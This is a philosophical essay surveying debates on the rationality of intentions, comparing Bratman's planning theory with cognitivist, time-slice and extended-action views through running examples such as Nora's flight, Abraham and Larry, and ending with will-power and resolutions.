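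Bratman's argument supports what he calls "a modest plan conservatism" about conduct over time. As Ferrero (2012) states the requirement in *Diachronic Constraints of Practical Rationality*, it is irrational to intend to do something later, remain confident throughout that one's grounds adequately support this intention, and then abandon it when the time comes. Nora may cancel her flight if her grounds for flying no longer seem adequate. But the requirement rules out the young man's switch if he still thinks his grounds for staying are adequate.

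### People who do not care about governing themselves

Millgram doubts that enough people have the end that Bratman relies on. The popularity of romance novels and thrillers suggests to him that many people yearn to be swept away by passions or events. People also have children, or take jobs that leave them at the mercy of an employer's whims, even though this makes it harder to plan their lives. A battalion commander takes orders from other people, but if his plans are incoherent, he seems to be making the same mistake as someone who runs her own life and has incoherent plans, so the same explanation should apply to both.

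Not all of this counts against Bratman. Parents who can no longer plan an evening may still be living by their own values, and a commander can govern how he carries out his orders. But even if the commander does not care about governing himself, his incoherent plans still seem defective, and Bratman has to explain why the commander has a reason to fix them. In *Rational Planning Agency*, Bratman argues that agents who can plan and govern themselves over time are under rational pressure to have self-governance over time as an end. Millgram worries that if it can be rational to adopt an end because it fits well with one's other attitudes, people should be able to acquire many other ends in the same way. That would change Bratman's picture of practical reasoning much more than he seems to intend.

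Millgram suggests another reading of the argument that does not require anyone to have this end. On this reading, there is no fact about where a planner stands on a matter until her intentions about it are coherent, so until then the question of what it would be rational for her to conclude does not arise.

This reading depends on the claim that incoherence leaves a person without a clear stand, which Brunero disputes. He imagines that he intends to propose changes to his department's graduate programme and believes that he must first send a draft to his colleagues. He gets distracted and never forms an intention to prepare the draft. He is furious with himself because his values, policies and judgement all favour the changes, so it is perfectly clear where he stands even though he is incoherent.

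Brunero also argues that ambivalent people may lack a clear stand without being irrational. In his example, Sally would find a career in philosophy fulfilling, but a job in Silicon Valley would let her give far more to charity, so she has good reasons to be drawn to both. Yet if incoherence is a fault because it leaves a person without a clear stand, Sally seems to have as strong a reason to stop being ambivalent as she would have to stop being incoherent.

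Bratman could try to answer both objections by saying that only a person's plans determine where she stands. Sally would then have a clear stand once she decided on graduate school, however mixed her feelings, and Brunero would have none on the proposed changes until he made his plans coherent. But the argument would then be much less informative, because telling someone that she has no clear stand would come close to telling her that her plans are incoherent, and she could still ask why that matters. The appeal to self-governance seemed to answer that question because a person's standpoint also includes what she values.

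In *Synchronic Plan Rationality*, Shemmer (2025) reaches the more limited conclusion that people have general reasons to keep their plans consistent, but self-governance does not give them a reason to do so on every occasion. Shemmer thinks these general reasons are enough to show how central plans are to deliberation, but they do not explain what was wrong with Nora's intentions on Friday.

### Whether shuffling is a fault

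Bratman's argument from self-governance is weaker for conduct over time. In *On self-governance over time* (2021), Tenenbaum grants that self-governance can support requirements such as means-end coherence at a single moment, but doubts that the argument extends across time.

Ferrero asks what difference the earlier decision has made. The young man may have promised his mother that he will stay, or turned down a place on a boat to England. If as a result he now has more reason to stay than to go, these ordinary reasons are enough, and he needs no special requirement. If his reasons still do not settle the matter, it is hard to see why switching would be irrational. He would commit the sunk-cost fallacy if he stayed only because of the trouble he has already taken. Ferrero agrees that someone who often shuffled might waste a lot of time and effort. But this is a reason to avoid the habit,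 whereas Bratman wanted a reason that applies in each case.

In *A counterfactual account of diachronic structural rationality*, Altner (2021) thinks that a decision can bind a person more firmly than this. When reasons do not settle a choice, a person may have to settle it by an act of will, and a theory of rationality should explain how that is possible. Altner proposes that new information should lead a person to reconsider if and only if it would have changed her overall assessment had she known it when she first deliberated. If the young man learns that his mother is going to live with her sister, he may have to reconsider, but waking up in a different mood is not a reason to do so. This fits the ordinary view that he has not settled anything if he may leave for England tomorrow on a whim. But Altner does not argue directly for the proposal's underlying assumption that a person should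 stick to an intention because of the deliberation that produced it.

Bratman concedes that when two options are not comparable, a further consideration in favour of one may leave them still not comparable. So the young man may care about governing himself over time, count this in favour of staying, and still find that neither option is better. If he then leaves to fight, he loses some self-governance over time, but he may have made no mistake.

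## The view that requirements on plans come from requirements on belief

On Friday Nora intended both to catch the Sunday flight and to be at Anna's dinner. Bratman's two justifications, from the usefulness of planning and from self-governance, had trouble explaining what was wrong with that. Another explanation is that her beliefs were inconsistent. If intending to do something involves believing that you will do it, then Nora believed that she would be on the plane, that she would be at the dinner, and that she couldn't do both. These beliefs can't all be true, and holding inconsistent beliefs is a fault even if it never does any harm, so it doesn't matter that the airline cancelled the flight on Saturday.

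Bratman named this approach "cognitivism about practical reason" when he reviewed a book by David Velleman. Cognitivists differ in how much they claim. In *Cognitivism about Practical Rationality*, Brunero takes the core claim to be that requirements on beliefs explain some of the requirements on intentions. Gilbert Harman argued for a version in 1976, and Velleman, Kieran Setiya and R. Jay Wallace have defended others.

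### Why intending might involve believing

If someone asks Nora about Sunday, she will say "I'm going to fly home", which is also how she would state a belief about the future. "I'm going to fly home, but I don't believe I will" sounds as odd as "It's raining, but I don't believe it is." Brunero doubts that all intentions follow this pattern. A golfer facing a difficult putt would more naturally say "I'm going to try to make it" than "I'm going to make it."

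Cognitivism would also explain why deciding usually tells us what we will do. Holton (2009) notes in *Velleman on Intention* that it is not obvious how Bratman can explain coordination if people can intend to do something without believing they will do it. Velleman asks why anyone should plan on his being in Chicago if he has no view about whether he will be there. Brunero replies that people often coordinate without assuming success. A basketball player who sees a teammate shoot gets into position for the rebound, and she wouldn't bother if she assumed the ball was going in. Likewise, Nora's brother might drive to the airport if he thought it very likely, though not certain, that she would be on the plane. So coordination seems to require that deciding makes us more confident about what we will do, but not that we believe it outright.

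The view has two further attractions. First, it explains why the requirements are strict. If Nora merely had a reason to aim at consistency, a large enough advantage could outweigh that reason, but no advantage makes it reasonable to believe a contradiction. Second, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy emphasises, cognitivism promises to unify the three uses of "intention". If intentions are plans, it is unclear why intentional actions done on the spur of the moment should involve an intention. On the cognitivist view, someone who waves to a friend and someone who has booked a flight both have beliefs about their own conduct, one about the present and the other about the future.

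### Deriving means-end coherence

The explanation of means-end coherence takes more steps. Let E be catching the flight and M be ordering a cab. Nora intends E and believes that she will manage it only if she intends M, but she does not intend M. If intending involves believing, the derivation runs as follows:

1. Nora believes that she will do E, because she intends to.
2. She believes that she will do E only if she intends M.
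3. It follows from these two beliefs that she intends M. She must therefore believe that she intends M, or give up one of the two beliefs.

Step 3 relies on closure, the rule that someone who believes P, and believes that if P then Q, must either believe Q or give up one of the other two beliefs. If Nora stops believing that she will catch the flight, she no longer intends to catch it. If she stops believing that she needs to intend to order a cab, she is no longer neglecting a means she thinks necessary. Either change makes her plans coherent. But if she only comes to believe that she intends to order a cab, her plans may still be incoherent, because means-end coherence requires her to actually intend it.

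To complete the derivation, a cognitivist needs the further premise that it is irrational, by the standards that apply to beliefs, for someone in Nora's position to believe falsely that she intends M. Setiya has argued for such a premise, but Bratman and Brunero think the gap remains.

Bratman objects that people can be wrong about what they intend. Suppose Nora was comparing cab firms on Saturday when the phone rang, and afterwards she mistakenly thought she had chosen one. She now believes that she will catch the flight, that she needs to intend to order a cab, and that she does intend to. Her beliefs fit together, but she hasn't settled on ordering a cab, and nothing will prompt her to ring for one at six on Sunday.

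Brunero suggests that a cognitivist should accept that Nora is not irrational in this case. We already excuse people for similar ignorance. If Nora didn't know that she needed a cab, no one would call her incoherent for not intending to order one. Someone who means to buy a house next year may also trust herself to deal with the paperwork when the time comes. She isn't irrational for having no intention about it yet, even if her trust turns out to be mistaken.

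This reply is fairly convincing. Nora would sincerely say that the cab was settled, and "forgetful" seems a better word for her than "irrational". But the reply narrows what cognitivism explains. The cognitivist's requirement concerns only what a person believes is in her plans, whereas Bratman's concerns what is actually in them, because a plan with no cab in it will not get Nora to the airport, whatever she believes about it.

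### Agents who want to understand themselves

A belief about the future doesn't usually make a person do anything, so a cognitivist also has to explain how the belief involved in an intention leads to action. In *Practical Reflection* (1989), Velleman answered that people have a general desire to know what they are doing. Once Nora expects to order a cab, she can satisfy this desire by ordering one. If she did something else, she would no longer understand what she was doing. Her expectation therefore gives her a motive to make it come true. Velleman defined intentions as self-fulfilling expectations that arise from a desire for their fulfilment and that represent themselves as such. He later replaced the desire for self-knowledge with an aim that need not be one of the person's desires. On his view, practical reasoning is a kind of theoretical reasoning, in which working out what to do is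 a way of working out what one will do.

Bratman objects that the mechanism would work on too many beliefs, which he calls the problem of promiscuity. If people have a general tendency to do what they expect themselves to do, Nora should be somewhat inclined to trip on the airport steps when she expects to trip. Velleman can deny that this expectation is an intention, since it does not arise from a desire to trip. But that doesn't explain why the desire for self-knowledge moves her to order the cab but doesn't move her to trip.

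Cognitivists have tried to distinguish intentions from other expectations in different ways. Marušić and Schwenkler, in *Intending is Believing*, argue that an intention is simply a belief held on the basis of practical reasoning. They use Anscombe's example of someone who says "I am going to fail this exam." She may be predicting failure because she hasn't studied, or she may have decided to fail to impress someone she is in love with. She believes the same thing in both cases, but in the second she believes it because she sees failing as worthwhile. Their account also explains why the unwilling addict doesn't intend to take the drug. He expects to take it because of evidence about himself, not because he sees any point in taking it.

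Ratoff (2023), in *Radical Cognitivism about Practical Reason*, tries to do without a separate kind of practical reasoning. He treats even desires as beliefs, and intentions as predictions that people make from evidence alone. Nora, for example, knows from experience that she and other people tend to pursue certain outcomes for their own sake. She predicts that she will do so again, and then works out which of her actions would be most likely to bring those outcomes about. The theory is attractive because it needs only one kind of mental state and one set of norms. It might seem to imply that if you have evidence that you will offend your host, you have a reason to offend him. Ratoff replies that evidence about what you will do gives you a reason only if it concerns what you will do as an end, or as a means to one, and only if it leads to the action in the right way. This avoids the absurd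 result, but he must then explain, without appealing to ordinary desires, what it is to pursue something as an end.

Critics also question whether people are entitled to the beliefs that cognitivists attribute to them. Paul Grice complained that if deciding were a way of forming a belief, it would be "a case of licensed wishful thinking". When Nora decides on Thursday to fly, the appeal of flying seems to lead her to believe that she will. Harman and Velleman reply that she doesn't need sufficient evidence beforehand. If she knows that her decisions about such things are usually effective, she has good evidence as soon as she decides. Critics answer that this reasoning would also allow someone with no evidence that he can leap a chasm to believe that he can, if he knew that believing it would ensure success. Setiya suggests that a person may form such a belief without prior evidence when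 she knows how to do what she has decided to do. This would allow Nora's belief, since she knows how to catch a plane, but not the leaper's.

### Intending while doubting success

The derivation of means-end coherence starts from Nora's belief that she will catch the flight. Bratman argues that people can intend to do something without believing that they will do it. He describes a cyclist who intends to stop at a bookshop on the way home but knows that he tends to go on "autopilot" while riding. The cyclist believes neither that he will stop nor that he won't. Brunero gives the example of a man who intends to lift a heavy log off his porch but has no idea whether he will succeed.

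Harman responds that these people intend only to try. But Brunero argues that this would preserve the link between intention and belief while undermining the explanation that the link was meant to support. Suppose the man believes that he can lift the log only if he bends his knees, and does not intend to bend them. He is surely incoherent. But bending his knees may not be necessary for *trying* to lift the log, since last time he tried with his legs straight and failed. If he intends only to try, he isn't neglecting any means that he thinks necessary. Velleman distinguishes plans, which settle what will happen, from goals, which people pursue without regarding the outcome as settled. This distinction faces the same problem, because someone with the goal of lifting the log is also incoherent if he neglects the means.

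A cognitivist could say that a man who knows he has to bend his knees and doesn't intend to is not really trying. This is plausible in the log example but less so in the cyclist's, since he can try to stop at the bookshop and fail because he doesn't think of it when he reaches the turning.

Other cognitivists require a weaker belief. Wallace (2001), in *Normativity, Commitment, and Instrumental Reason*, starts by observing that people do not have to take the means to everything they desire. Brunero's *Two Approaches to Instrumental Rationality and Belief Consistency* explains that, for Wallace, a person can want global warming to end immediately while believing that this is impossible, but cannot intend it. Wallace therefore holds that intending to do something involves believing that it is possible. If Nora intends to catch the flight but doesn't intend to order a cab, she believes that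 she can catch the flight. She also believes that she can catch it only if she intends to order a cab, and if she is minimally self-aware, she believes that she doesn't intend to order one. Wallace concludes that her beliefs are inconsistent.

Brunero thinks this argument depends on a logical mistake. Hank can't go to Nashville without going to Tennessee, and he isn't going to Tennessee. But it is still possible for him to go to Nashville, because he could go to both. In the same way, Nora can believe that she doesn't intend to order a cab and also that it is possible for her to catch the flight, since she could still form the intention.

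Brunero proposes a version that avoids the mistake. Nora believes that she doesn't intend to order a cab, and that if she doesn't, she certainly won't catch the flight. By closure, she should conclude that she certainly won't catch it, or give up one of these beliefs. This version assumes only that nobody intends to do what they are certain they won't do. The cyclist and the man with the log are not counterexamples, because they are merely unsure whether they will do what they intend. Anscombe thought even this assumption was false, and gave the example of a man hanging from a ledge who intends to hold on although he is certain he will fall. Brunero replies that the man may intend only to hold on for as long as he can, which he believes he will do.

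Weakening the belief makes it much harder to explain plan consistency. On Wallace's view, Nora believes on Friday that it is possible for her to catch the flight and possible for her to go to the dinner. These beliefs do not contradict each other. Robert Audi's requirement, that a person must think success more likely than not, does better with two conflicting plans but fails with more. Brunero imagines a farmer who grows five kinds of fruit and each day picks four of them at random to take to market. A shopper who knows this can think she has about an 80 per cent chance of finding any particular fruit, so she can consistently believe of each fruit that she will probably buy it. But if she intends to buy all five, her intentions conflict with what she knows. Cognitivists can therefore allow for intending under doubt, but only by giving up the simple explanation of Nora's mistake that made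 their view attractive.

### Dropping the end or taking the means

Brunero's main objection applies even to his own improved version of the view. If Nora doesn't intend to order a cab, she can usually tell this by introspection, and she has good evidence that she needs to order one to catch her plane. If she follows the evidence, she should conclude that she will miss the plane, and so stop intending to catch it. In nearly every such case, the rules for belief would favour giving up the end. But means-end coherence is neutral between giving up the end and intending the means, and most of us would expect Nora to order the cab.

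Marušić and Schwenkler's account suggests a reply. Whether Nora orders a cab is up to her, so she shouldn't treat her present lack of an intention as fixed and predict from it what she will do. Closure requires her to change something, and she can decide what to change by reasoning about whether the trip is worth the cab fare. This seems to be the best answer available, though it assumes that practical reasoning differs from reasoning about evidence. Ratoff cannot use it in this form. He would have to find the answer in Nora's record of doing what it takes to get home.

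Cognitivism leaves other requirements unexplained. It seems irrational to believe that one ought to do something without intending to do it, and Brunero knows of no cognitivist explanation of that.

### Changing one's mind

Consistency and closure both concern what a person believes at one moment. If Nora decides on Thursday to fly and on Saturday to stay, without learning anything new, her belief about Sunday changes, but she breaks neither rule as long as that belief fits with her other beliefs on each day.

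A cognitivist might look for a rule about how beliefs should change over time. If Nora stopped believing that the plane leaves at eight without learning anything new, she would be making a mistake, because her evidence would still support the belief. But her belief that she will fly did not rest on sufficient evidence from before she decided. If Harman and Velleman are right, her decision on Thursday gave her evidence that she would fly, and her decision on Saturday gives her the same kind of evidence that she will stay, so the evidence does not favour the earlier belief.

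Velleman's appeal to a desire for self-knowledge doesn't help much either. If Nora has expected since Saturday to stay, she will understand what she is doing when she stays on Sunday evening. Constantly changing her mind would make her conduct hard for her to predict, but changing it once need not.

Marušić and Schwenkler can explain one way intentions are stable. Suppose Nora knows that she has often given in when friends begged her to stay. If her belief that she will fly were an ordinary prediction, she would have to become less confident. On their view, she may keep the belief and respond to the difficulty by packing early or asking her brother to ring at six. Only evidence that she cannot go would require her to weaken or revise it. So she does not have to abandon a resolution just because she expects to be tempted. But she may also decide that the flight isn't worth the effort without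 breaking any rule for belief. Sartre's young man breaks none either if he leaves for England, since at each stage he believes that he will do what he then intends.

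## The view that a past decision has no authority of its own

If Nora breaks no rule for belief by deciding on Thursday to fly and on Saturday to stay, perhaps she has done nothing wrong. Davidson's comparison of an intention to an interim report suggests this, since a committee that reviews the same evidence and reaches a different conclusion doesn't have to defer to its earlier report. On this view, Nora's decision recorded how the options looked to her on Thursday. If she has no time to think on Sunday, she may do well to trust it, as she might trust a sensible friend. But if she does think, only the reasons she has on Sunday count.

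This idea generalizes to time-slice rationality, the view that what it is rational for a person to do now depends only on her present attitudes. As Tenenbaum explains in *Precis of rational powers in action* (2023), decision theory lends itself to this view because it evaluates a choice by the preferences a person has when she makes it. The past can still matter through its present effects. Nora may remember why she chose the flight, hold a ticket she can't return, or know that her brother is expecting her. But suppose a second woman has the same desires, beliefs, ticket and brother on Sunday, but was given her ticket and never decided to fly. It is hard to see why Nora should have to go to the airport if the other woman doesn't have to.

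Tenenbaum, in *Minimalism about Intention*, supports this with a comparison to belief. In a difficult trial, the evidence may leave jurors free either to believe that the defendant is guilty or to suspend judgement, so two jurors can disagree without either being irrational. If so, it seems that a single juror can also be confident on Monday and more cautious on Tuesday without being irrational. Tenenbaum doesn't think this argument is decisive, and intentions may need to persist in a way that beliefs don't, because people rely on them to settle matters that the evidence leaves open.

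### Incoherence as a symptom

Someone who thinks that only present reasons count still has to explain why incoherent plans seem irrational. Raz (2005), in *The Myth of Instrumental Rationality*, imagines a woman who has resolved to buy a car. She knows that she can't buy it without making an offer, but she has no intention of making one. She seems irrational whether or not the car is worth buying.

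Raz denies that resolving to do something gives a person a reason to take the means to it. If it did, a would-be murderer could give himself a reason to buy poison by making it his goal to kill someone. In Raz's view, reasons to take means come from the value of what the means make possible. His "facilitative principle" holds that if a person has an undefeated reason to do something, she has reason to carry out any one, but only one, of the plans that would enable her to do it. This applies whatever her goals are. For example, if Annabel cares only about her career and feeding her two-year-old is not one of her goals, she still has a reason to buy him food.

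So Raz, following Bratman's early work, locates the car buyer's mistake in how she thinks and forms intentions, rather than in her ignoring a reason that her end has given her. She may be weak-willed, or she may dither until the car is gone. But these defects affect the choice of ends too. One teacher believes that he ought to care about teaching well and can't bring himself to. Another does care, and believes that his students need detailed comments on their essays, but never writes any. Both are weak-willed, and Raz thinks they fall short of the same standard. He concludes that no special kind of rationality governs the step from ends to means.

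Raz also denies that people have a reason to remove contradictions as such. Someone who discovers that three of her beliefs can't all be true learns that at least one is false, but not which. She may do better to keep all three for now than to drop a true one, and Raz thinks the same is true of intentions. Nora's clashing plans for Sunday show that something is wrong, but the clash doesn't give her a reason to drop either the flight or the dinner. She has to consider the reasons for each to decide which to drop.

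In *Why be rational?*, Niko Kolodny (2005) argues more generally that there are no reasons to comply with the requirements of rationality as such. He thinks we feel pressure to comply because of our beliefs about reasons. If Nora believes that she has conclusive reason to catch the plane, and that only a cab will get her there, she will feel that she must order one. On Kolodny's account, she is moved by the reason she thinks she has, and a rule about coherence adds nothing to it. Tenenbaum notes that Kolodny later denied that there are any requirements of practical coherence. This denial rests on the thought that people who respond properly to their reasons will end up with coherent plans without trying to, and that people whose plans conflict have missed a reason.

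This view handles Nora's double booking rather well. On Friday she believed she could not both catch the flight and go to the dinner, so by her own beliefs she had no good reason to intend both. The cancellation on Saturday doesn't change that.

The missed reason is harder to identify when the options are equally good or can't be compared, because a person then has sufficient reason for each. Cullity (2008), in *Decisions, Reasons and Rationality*, considers a choice between holidays in Melbourne and Tasmania. He has sufficient reason to choose either and a decisive reason not to choose both, so once he has chosen Tasmania, he no longer has sufficient reason to choose Melbourne. If a friend then offers him spare maps, he has reason to take only the one of Tasmania. This isn't bootstrapping, because his decision has removed a sufficient reason without creating a new one. But the argument assumes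 that he will act on his decision unless he changes it. It rules out planning both holidays, but he is still free to give up Tasmania for Melbourne.

Raz concedes much to planning theorists. He counts the ability to stick to a conclusion as one of a rational agent's capacities, and thinks that changing course every other day makes people less effective. He also accepts that a goal can strengthen a reason, provided the goal is worth having. For example, running a marathon on August 20th matters far more to a man who has set out to run one every day that month than to someone who is only curious about marathons.

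Bratman can accept much of this, since he too denies that an intention is an ordinary reason to be weighed with the others. But he thinks plans need standards of their own. He appeals to the value of governing oneself to answer the claim that there is no reason to be coherent as such. He also objects to treating a decision as a report on the merits of the options. When two flights suit Nora equally well, an accurate report would show only that either will do, but her decision also settles which one she will take.

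### Broome's middle position

John Broome agrees that intentions are not reasons, but he thinks they bind people in another way. In *Are intentions reasons?*, Broome (2001) describes the requirement they impose as strict but relative. Cullity gives Broome's original formula for means and ends: you ought to see to it that, if you intend an end and believe that a certain means is necessary, you intend the means. The "ought" covers the whole conditional, so it doesn't follow that someone with a bad end ought to take the means to it. The requirement is strict because no advantage outweighs it, and relative because it concerns only how one state fits with another. On this view, an intention binds Nora as long as she holds it, and she can free herself by repudiating it.

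Raz objects that this still gives the would-be murderer a reason to buy poison. Suppose there is a reason to see to it that one either gives up an end or takes the means to it. Taking the means is one way of doing this, so Raz infers that there is a reason to take them. But if a reason to post a letter were also a reason to post it or burn it, the same inference would yield a reason to burn it. Raz therefore has to deny that a reason to do one thing is also a reason to do either that thing or another.

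Broome can avoid the objection by refusing to call the requirement a reason. In *Practical reason*, he separates what rationality requires of a person from what she has reason to do. The murderer who doesn't buy the poison is then irrational, even though he has no reason to buy it. This seems consistent, but it raises Kolodny's question of why anyone should care about being rational in this sense. Kolodny also denies that every requirement has Broome's conditional form. Suppose Nora judges that she ought to leave for the airport but doesn't intend to go. She could satisfy a requirement of that form by dropping the judgement just because she doesn't intend to go, which hardly seems like reasoning.

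Broome asks much less of people over time. According to Altner, Broome's 2013 theory contains only a minimal requirement of this kind, which is that it is irrational to forget an intention. Tenenbaum thinks even this is too much. He imagines a driver who will come to 50 forks in the road, with both branches equally good each time. Deciding so often while driving would make the driver tired and irritable, so he makes all the decisions before he leaves, expecting to remember about 40. If forgetting the other ten were irrational, the driver would have some reason not to decide in advance, and in a close case that reason could be decisive. But nobody would think it a sensible reason to put off the decisions.

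### Abraham at the foot of the mountain

Broome's story of Abraham is a harder test for anyone who looks only at present reasons. Obeying God and saving Isaac are incommensurable: neither is better, and they are not equally good. Abraham may therefore set out, and he may turn back at the foot of the mountain. Each choice is permissible, but together they are worse than staying at home because they damage Isaac's trust.

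Abraham may still turn back, even though this is worse than never having set out, because incommensurable options often remain incommensurable when one of them gets slightly better or worse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Kay, for whom neither a six-day beach holiday with her children nor a two-month painting course is better. A seventh day at the beach would improve the holiday without making it better than the course. If the two had been exactly equal, the extra day would have made the holiday better. Likewise, if staying at home and sacrificing Isaac were exactly equal, the damage to Isaac's trust would make turning back the worse option, and Abraham would have to go on.

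If Abraham expected when he set out that he would turn back, his mistake was to go at all, because he would give his son a terrible fright for nothing. A time-slice theorist can recognise that mistake, since he made it at a single moment. But if he sincerely expected to obey, he made no such mistake at home, and by the time he reached the mountain he had already lost Isaac's trust, whatever he did next.

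Tenenbaum thinks we should then accept that the change of mind was not irrational. In his own example, Larry can't rank becoming a professional footballer against staying at home with his children. He decides on football and spends $200 on a ball and net. The next day he decides to stay at home instead, and for that he needs a $200 instructional DVD. He has wasted the $200 he spent on football, and he looks foolish.

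In a variation, Larry mishears a telephone call and thinks that his manager has dropped him from the team, so he reasonably gives up his intention to play football. He then learns that the call was from his cousin and had nothing to do with the team. He could go back to his plan, but he decides to stay at home. He has wasted the same $200 and seems neither more nor less foolish than in the original case. Yet he didn't break a rule against dropping intentions without good reason, because he had a good reason to drop this one. Tenenbaum concludes that our sense that Larry was irrational in the original case doesn't show that there is such a rule.

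Tenenbaum suggests that we think badly of Larry because we imagine him changing careers every day at $200 a time, which would soon leave him poor with nothing to show for it. But a rule against doing something too often doesn't forbid doing it occasionally. A guest who accepted every drink at a party would make a fool of himself, but that doesn't mean he should refuse them all. Tenenbaum also points out that Larry's attitudes may be incoherent at a single moment. On the first day, he might choose football over staying at home, but choose staying at home if it cost $200 more. That would be a fault in his dispositions that day, even if he never changed his mind.

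This seems to me the best reply available on Abraham's behalf, and it is a strong one.

A rule against changing one's mind would have required Abraham to kill Isaac, and it would not have restored Isaac's trust. Broome thinks Abraham may turn back as long as he repudiates his earlier intention. Tenenbaum thinks he doesn't need to repudiate it, provided he really has stopped pursuing the sacrifice. Bratman would say Abraham governs himself less well over time if he switches, but he allows that such a switch may involve no mistake, so the three views differ little on this case.

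They differ more over what makes decisions dependable. Tenenbaum agrees that it is often useful to decide early. A driver who chooses the left branch before he reaches the fork won't have to deliberate with impatient drivers behind him. But Tenenbaum thinks this works only because intentions normally last until people act on them. Nora's brother can drive to the airport if she is likely to be on the plane, even though it needn't be irrational for her to change her mind. Bratman answers that stability is also a standard for planners, since we criticise them when their intentions are too unstable. Raz would agree about the general habit, so the remaining dispute is whether a single lapse is a fault.

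### Extended action in place of plans

Tenenbaum's own theory starts from actions that are under way, so it is not a time-slice view. It differs from decision theory, which starts from momentary preferences, and from Bratman's theory, which starts from intentions for the future and the roles they play. In Tenenbaum's basic pattern of practical reasoning, one action leads to another, as in "I am making a cake, so I am making the batter." He holds that a rational agent pursues sufficient means to the ends she is pursuing, and he derives the only other principle he needs from this one, that she must not pursue incompatible ends.

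Most actions have gaps in which the agent does something else. Someone baking a cake may turn on the oven, listen to the radio for a while, and then measure the flour. Listening to the radio is not part of baking, but the baking still limits what he can do in the meantime. If a friend rings to ask for help moving house, he will say he can't because he is baking a cake. In Bratman's theory, a plan sets this limit by filtering out options that conflict with it. Tenenbaum thinks the action can set the limit without a plan.

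The same holds for much longer projects. Suppose someone writes a book between 2010 and 2020. She doesn't begin with an exact idea of how long or how good it has to be. She can miss any one afternoon and still finish, as long as she works on enough others, and she doesn't need to have planned in advance which ones.

Tenenbaum illustrates how such projects fail with the example of reading Twitter when one means to get back to work. Suppose Nora has a memo due at five, and a decent one takes roughly two hours. At noon she has about three hours to spare, enough to read 1,080 tweets at ten seconds each. Ten seconds will never make the difference between a decent memo and a bad one, so each time she can reasonably prefer to read one more tweet. If she always acts on that preference, she won't write the memo.

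Tenenbaum argues that her end is too indeterminate to fix a last tweet after which she has to stop, or at least one that she could know about. Instead, she has many permissions to stop reading even though she would prefer to go on, and she must use some of them. If she never does, she has been irrational over the afternoon, although she was not irrational at any moment in it. In Tenenbaum's terms, rationality over a period does not supervene on rationality at each moment in it, meaning that whether she is rational at each moment doesn't settle whether she is rational over the whole period.

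Quinn's self-torturer is in a similar position if he has a vague project of living without serious pain. He may stop at a low setting even though he prefers the next one, and he must stop somewhere acceptable, but there may be no best place to stop. For the same reason, Tenenbaum thinks people should often aim for enough of something, such as money or professional success, instead of the most they can get. Bratman traces the need for planning to our limited time and attention, but Tenenbaum's argument would apply even to someone with unlimited powers of thought, because indeterminate ends like these have no maximum.

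### The gap before the first step

If extended actions do all this, it is unclear what is left for intentions about the future. Tenenbaum tries to show that nothing is, using the example of a December holiday. He judges that he should go somewhere, finds several destinations equally good, and settles on Paris. A few days later his pay arrives, and he buys a nonrefundable ticket. Before he chose Paris, anything he had to do followed from his judgement that he should take a holiday. After he has bought the ticket, what he has to do follows from what he has done and from his judgements about what to do next. A special requirement on intentions could therefore make a difference only in the few days between choosing Paris and buying the ticket. But if he drops Paris for London in those days, he will still have an equally good holiday, so Tenenbaum sees nothing irrational in switching. And if he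 may drop the intention, he argues, it can't put him under an independent requirement to take the means to carrying it out.

Michael Thompson, a follower of Anscombe, would deny that there is any such gap. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he holds that to intend to do something is already to be in progress towards doing it, rather than to be in a static mental state. The progress may be so slight that it would be odd to mention it. In support, he points out that we explain actions by other actions as readily as by intentions. A man may be breaking eggs because he intends to make an omelette, or because he is making one. We would expect both explanations to be available if intending is itself a way of being in progress.

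Thompson's view would help Tenenbaum because the ordinary norms of action would then apply to the days before the ticket. But some intentions are hard to describe as actions in progress. A person may intend to blink at three o'clock tomorrow, which takes no preparation. Another may still intend to walk home by the shortest route, unaware that he has taken a wrong turn, and so would be in the course of doing something he can no longer do. Someone else may intend to read tonight if there is nothing on the radio. It is hard to say what she is already doing, whereas Bratman can simply say that she has a conditional plan.

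Bratman can also question whether extended actions can be explained without plans. When someone bakes a cake, turning on the oven and measuring the flour are parts of one action, but listening to the radio in between is not. A natural explanation is that the baker intends to make a cake and does the first two things to carry out that intention. Tenenbaum would answer that the baker's making the cake already explains why he does them. They disagree partly about whether the intention or the action is more basic, and the example alone doesn't settle that.

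Plans have a clearer advantage in Nora's afternoon. On Tenenbaum's theory, she must stop reading at some acceptable point, but she doesn't have to stop at any particular moment. If she decides at noon to start the memo at two, she has something definite to act on, and a colleague who needs to add figures to her draft knows when to expect it. Tenenbaum can agree that this is sensible. He thinks that ends such as coordination and self-governance give people reasons to plan, which they must weigh against their other reasons. But he would not call Nora irrational just for starting at five past two, and Bratman need not either, since he doesn't think every small departure from a plan is a failure of reason.

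## Keeping resolutions: will-power and bargaining with oneself

Deciding at noon to start the memo at two helps Nora only if she starts at about two, and by then she will probably want to read a little longer. She can foresee this, just as she could on Thursday that her friends would beg her to stay. Such desires may lead her to abandon an ordinary intention, so she may form a resolution. Philosophers and psychologists disagree about how people keep resolutions.

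### Weakness of will and acting against one's judgement

Philosophers have traditionally identified weakness of will with akrasia, which is intentionally acting against one's own judgement of what is best. In *How Is Strength of Will Possible?*, Richard Holton (2003) thinks they are different failings. He imagines a man who is convinced that he should give up meat but goes on eating it. If the man has repeatedly vowed to stop and gives in each time he sees a rare steak, he is weak-willed. But if he admits without embarrassment that he is inconsistent, and says he never intended to stop, Holton doubts that we would call him weak-willed, even though he acts against his judgement just as much.

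In Holton's view, a weak-willed person unreasonably revises a resolution because of the desires she formed it to defeat. But breaking a resolution is sometimes reasonable. Someone might resolve to go without water for two days, just to see what it feels like, and find after one day that his thirst is far worse than he had imagined. He can then drink without being weak-willed, and would merely be stubborn if he refused.

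Holton at first claimed that this was what people mean by "weakness of will". Alfred Mele tested the claim with surveys, and Holton and May (2010), in *What in the world is weakness of will?*, gave it up after running their own experiments. They found that people apply the phrase more readily when someone acts against her judgement or breaks a resolution, and that their use of it also depends on whether the act is morally good or bad. Neither acting against one's judgement nor breaking a resolution is enough alone. Holton was wrong about the phrase, but the two failings are still distinct. If temptation changes someone's judgement, she can easily break a resolution without acting against her judgement.

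### How temptation changes a person's mind

Holton thinks that temptation usually works through a judgement shift, a change in what the person judges best. By Sunday afternoon Nora may no longer believe that she ought to fly home. She may have come to think that one more evening is worth missing Monday, so if she stays, she is doing what she now judges best.

Some of the evidence comes from experiments in which Walter Mischel and his colleagues offered children one treat at once, or a better reward if they waited for an adult to return. Seeing the rewards made it harder to wait, though Mischel had expected it to help. In a 1970 version with 32 nursery-school children, those who could see neither reward waited about eleven minutes on average, while those who could see both waited about one minute. The children who waited longest covered their eyes, sang or made up games, and one took a nap.

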